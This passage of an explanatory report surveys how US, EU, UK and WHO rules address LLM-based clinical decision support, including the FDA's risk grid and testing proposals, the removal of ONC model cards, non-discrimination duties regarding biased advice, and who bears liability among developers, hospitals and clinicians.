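| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starts a set of treatment orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat |

Risk depends on the harm a mistake could cause, as well as on how independently the model acts. A model that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat without supervision would rank as lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke unsupervised, because the wrong stroke treatment can cause fatal bleeding. Advice alone can also be risky. Innolitics reports that the paper rates advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk, but advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care as high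 risk.

The FDA would judge software by what it does, regardless of its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a firm instruction less directive. A conversation can start with general information and end with instructions, so the agency would consider how realistic conversations develop. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the agency is considering both failures to send patients to emergency care, which can delay treatment, and sending too many people, which causes anxiety and unnecessary care.

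The tool would rank fairly high on both axes if it advised a same-day electrocardiogram for the woman in the consultation, because the advice would direct an action and a wrong answer could be fatal. But the grid would apply only if the tool were a device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative tools are devices. A high-risk tool could therefore remain exempt because the clinician using it can, in principle, review its reasons.

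### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA also suggests testing these devices roughly the way medical schools and licensing boards test physicians. Benchmark tests, comparable to written exams, would come first, followed by a check of the device's performance in realistic clinical conditions. The developer would have to test the finished product, because instructions and search tools can change how the underlying model behaves.

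Innolitics lists ten proposed areas for the benchmark tests. One is performance in subgroups, including people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy. Others include recognizing emergencies, expressing uncertainty and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. The FDA would choose the areas that suit each product, so a developer might not have to cover all ten.

The clinical check could take five forms, which Innolitics ranks from least to most rigorous:

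- running the device on past patients' records
- running it during live care while hiding its output from clinicians
- testing it on actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial

The choice of comparison matters for fairness. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a consensus of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. If the typical clinician undertreats one group's pain, a device that does the same could pass a comparison with the median clinician. A consensus panel might set a better standard, though its members could share the same bias. A counterfactual test would avoid this problem because it compares the device's own answers when only the patient's group changes.

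Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper also omits a step that should come before testing. A developer must define what the product should do before setting a passing score, and the FDA gives no advice on how to do that for software whose outputs vary. The agency also asks how large the clinical studies should be, which matters most for detecting gaps in small groups.

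### More monitoring in exchange for less evidence?

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before launch if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. The developer could repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and look for drift. The developer and the FDA could also agree in advance on which changes the developer may make without a new application.

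Developers could solve the problem of small samples by monitoring outputs from many clinics together. By the earlier calculation, a single clinic could need more than five months to collect enough outputs from a small group of patients. A developer serving 100 such clinics could collect the same number in about two days. The developer would need access to the clinics' logs and to records of which patients belonged to the group, and clinicians would still have to read the outputs.

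Allowing less testing before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards is riskier if the monitoring turns out to be weak, because patients would then use a less tested product without the promised protection. Innolitics, which sells services to developers, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that evidence from before launch covers only one version and one population, and says the change would also save developers money. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice, and that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers.

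Under another proposal, companies that make the underlying models could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file, including results for patient subgroups and commitments to announce updates. Device developers could then refer to this file in their own applications. This would help the agency, but hospitals would not see the file, and a model company that expected poor subgroup results could decline to submit one.

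On its accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. After its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the FDA published an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

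### What physicians, industry and patients want

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that physicians' and hospitals' groups mostly asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Making the companies responsible would also reduce the providers' legal risk, but the argument is sound for bias, because a single hospital may have too few patients to detect it.

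Business groups are more worried about rigid rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to think about risk but opposes making them a new legal classification. It warns that if a small difference in rating led to much heavier requirements, companies would design products to stay just below the threshold. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples.

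The Chamber also objects to testing "competency", because a good score might suggest that software has a general, humanlike ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests could also detect bias better, since bias varied greatly between complaints in the counterfactual studies. But a developer that tested only a few tasks could miss a problem in the others.

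Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, even when companies don't market them for health. Healthcare Dive reports that when the FDA asked in 2025 about monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

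### Model cards for health-record software

Another federal rule has required developers to disclose information even when their software is not a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products in early 2024, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

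Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required certified software to provide a kind of model card for each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), counts 31 items on the card, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must be able to read a plain-language description, and that developers must disclose whether the tool uses demographic data or social factors such as housing.

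The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include an LLM that recommends treatment. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) explains that the definition covered recommendations based on patterns in training data, whatever the level of risk. But the duty applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*. A clinician who used a separate LLM service on her phone therefore got no such card.

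A new rule, HTI-5, removes the model cards and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. The government released it on October 26, 2026, and published it on October 28. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), delays a few provisions until January 1, 2027, and puts the rest into effect 60 days after publication. ONC's earlier *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* placed the change to decision support among the provisions that take effect after 60 days. Sixty days after publication is Sunday, December 27, and Nonalgorithmic gives the effective date as December 28. Developers therefore still have to provide the cards for a few more weeks.

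The government justified the change by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of producing them discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal non-discrimination rule. The health department estimates that HTI-5 as a whole, which also removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, will save $1.55 billion. EHR Association (2026), a trade group for software vendors, welcomed several of the changes while it was still reviewing the rule.

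Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that it matters little that clinicians don't read the cards at the bedside, because the main readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This argument is strong, because a committee comparing two products can use a list of training data even though a clinician treating a patient has no use for one.

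The government also relies on other regulators, but their oversight of LLM advice is weak. Much decision support is exempt from FDA review, and the non-discrimination rule applies to hospitals, which may now know less about what they buy. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again after each update. The cards did not prove that a product was fair, since developers wrote them and could mark some test results as unavailable. But they gave small hospitals information that those hospitals may now lack the bargaining power to obtain.

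### The federal non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from an LLM to a paper flowchart, even if the tool is exempt from FDA regulation.

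The rule prohibits hospitals from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts". In its explanation of the rule, the health department listed factors that it would consider:

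- the organization's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customized it
- whether the developer or anyone else had told it about a risk of discrimination
- whether it had a process for evaluating its tools

A large university hospital that rewrites a model's instructions would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic that uses the standard version. A hospital that knew its triage software rated women as less urgent and did nothing would have a weak defense. But judging hospitals by what they know creates a problem once the model cards disappear, because a hospital that receives less information from vendors will find fewer risks and can more easily argue that it had no reason to suspect any.

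The rule also fits LLMs imperfectly because it seems to have been written for formulas, such as the kidney equation with its multiplier for race. An LLM has no separate field for race or sex but reads both in the note, so a cautious hospital would treat every LLM tool that reads patient notes as covered. The duty to identify tools does not clearly extend to those that use proxy variables. Income and housing are not on the list of protected characteristics, although homelessness produced one of the largest differences in the counterfactual tests. A homeless patient could invoke the rule only if the difference also amounted to discrimination based on race, disability or another listed characteristic.

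The rule still binds hospitals, but two federal actions in 2025 limited its effect. In October a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulation's protections for gender identity, so the rule is less useful against the large differences that researchers found for transgender patients. An executive order in April also told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Bias in an LLM usually takes this form, so federal enforcement against it is less likely than it was in 2024.

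### State laws

Several states have passed laws on AI in health care, most of which deal with disclosure and human review. These four are among the most relevant to clinicians' tools.

| Law | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Health facilities must label AI-written messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them |
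| Illinois HB 1806 | August 2025 | A licensed professional must review and approve AI-generated therapy recommendations and treatment plans |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Providers must tell patients when they use AI in their care, and nobody may use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully |

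None of the four requires anyone to compare a tool's advice between groups of patients. Under HB 149's discrimination provision, an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove intent, so a developer whose model accidentally underrates women's symptoms would probably not violate it. California's exemption depends on human review, which catches bias poorly. The Texas disclosure rules could help patients ask questions, but a patient who learns that her doctor used AI still can't tell whether its advice would have been different for a patient from another group.

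States have gone further with insurers. A separate Texas law, SB 815, requires a qualified human reviewer to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. It also lets the state's insurance department audit health plans' algorithms, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A similar power to audit clinical tools would let a state look for bias without waiting for a patient to complain.

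### The European Union's AI Act

Under European law, software that helps diagnose or treat an individual patient is generally a medical device, even if a clinician can review its advice. Most decision support needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies devices that need such an assessment as high-risk AI systems. It separately lists emergency triage software as high-risk.

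The Act will require developers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that represent the intended patients reasonably well, and to check for biases that could harm health or cause discrimination. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards if they need it to detect and correct bias. This partly addresses the problem that hospitals and developers don't know which patients belong to which group. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also reduce the risk of the loop described earlier, in which biased outputs return as inputs.

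The Act requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on such systems), and override or stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties are better than just an instruction to "keep a human in the loop". But trained physicians still followed wrong advice in the experiments described earlier, so compliance will not guarantee that anyone catches the errors.

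After launch, developers must collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the developer about risks. A bias that appears only across several hospitals should therefore be easier to find if hospitals send the developer their information and the developer compares groups.

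These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as emergency triage and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The drawback is that hospitals will install many tools before the duties begin, and a high-risk system already on the market by then will generally be exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly.

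Existing European device law applies in the meantime and requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, but it does not set out the same detailed duties on biased data and automation bias.

### The World Health Organization and the United Kingdom

The World Health Organization's January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include LLMs that also accept images or other data, recommends that independent auditors assess these models after release, when they are in large-scale use, and publish results separately by characteristics such as age, race and disability. This recommendation is closer than any US requirement to what is needed to detect unfair advice, but it has no force unless a government adopts it.

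In the United Kingdom, software with a medical purpose is a medical device even if a clinician makes the final decision. Much of it falls into the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has planned to move riskier software into higher classes. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a program for testing AI devices and the rules that might govern them. In September 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in health care.

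England's National Health Service divides responsibility more clearly than US law does. One safety standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to identify and control clinical risks. A second, DCB0160, requires the organization that installs the software to do the same for its own setting. The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, such as sex, race and disability. These rules give a hospital good reason to test an LLM on its own patients, but none of them requires a counterfactual test or sets a maximum gap between groups.

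### Which duties fall on whom

| | Developer | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Follow device rules if the tool is a device; provide model cards for certified software until December 28, 2026 | Avoid discrimination and make reasonable efforts to find and reduce its risk | Use reasonable care; follow state rules on review and disclosure |
| European Union, once the high-risk duties apply | Check data for bias, design for human oversight, monitor the product and report serious incidents | Assign trained overseers, monitor use, keep logs and report risks | Carry out the assigned oversight; meet national professional standards |
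| England | Follow device rules and control clinical risks | Control risks in the local setting and consider effects on equality | Meet professional standards |

In the United States, contracts can shift the cost of these duties. For example, an indemnification clause can require a hospital to pay if a patient sues the vendor. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a framework that would divide liability among physicians, developers and health systems. It also criticizes vendors' use of these clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework is not law, and the AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from sharing liability.

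If the woman sent home with an antacid sued, her clinician's liability would still depend on whether he had used reasonable care. The hospital might also have broken the non-discrimination rule if it had ignored evidence that the tool missed heart problems more often in women. The vendor's liability would depend on state law, the contract and whether the tool counted as a medical device. If nobody had compared the tool's advice for men and women, her lawyers might struggle to prove that bias contributed.
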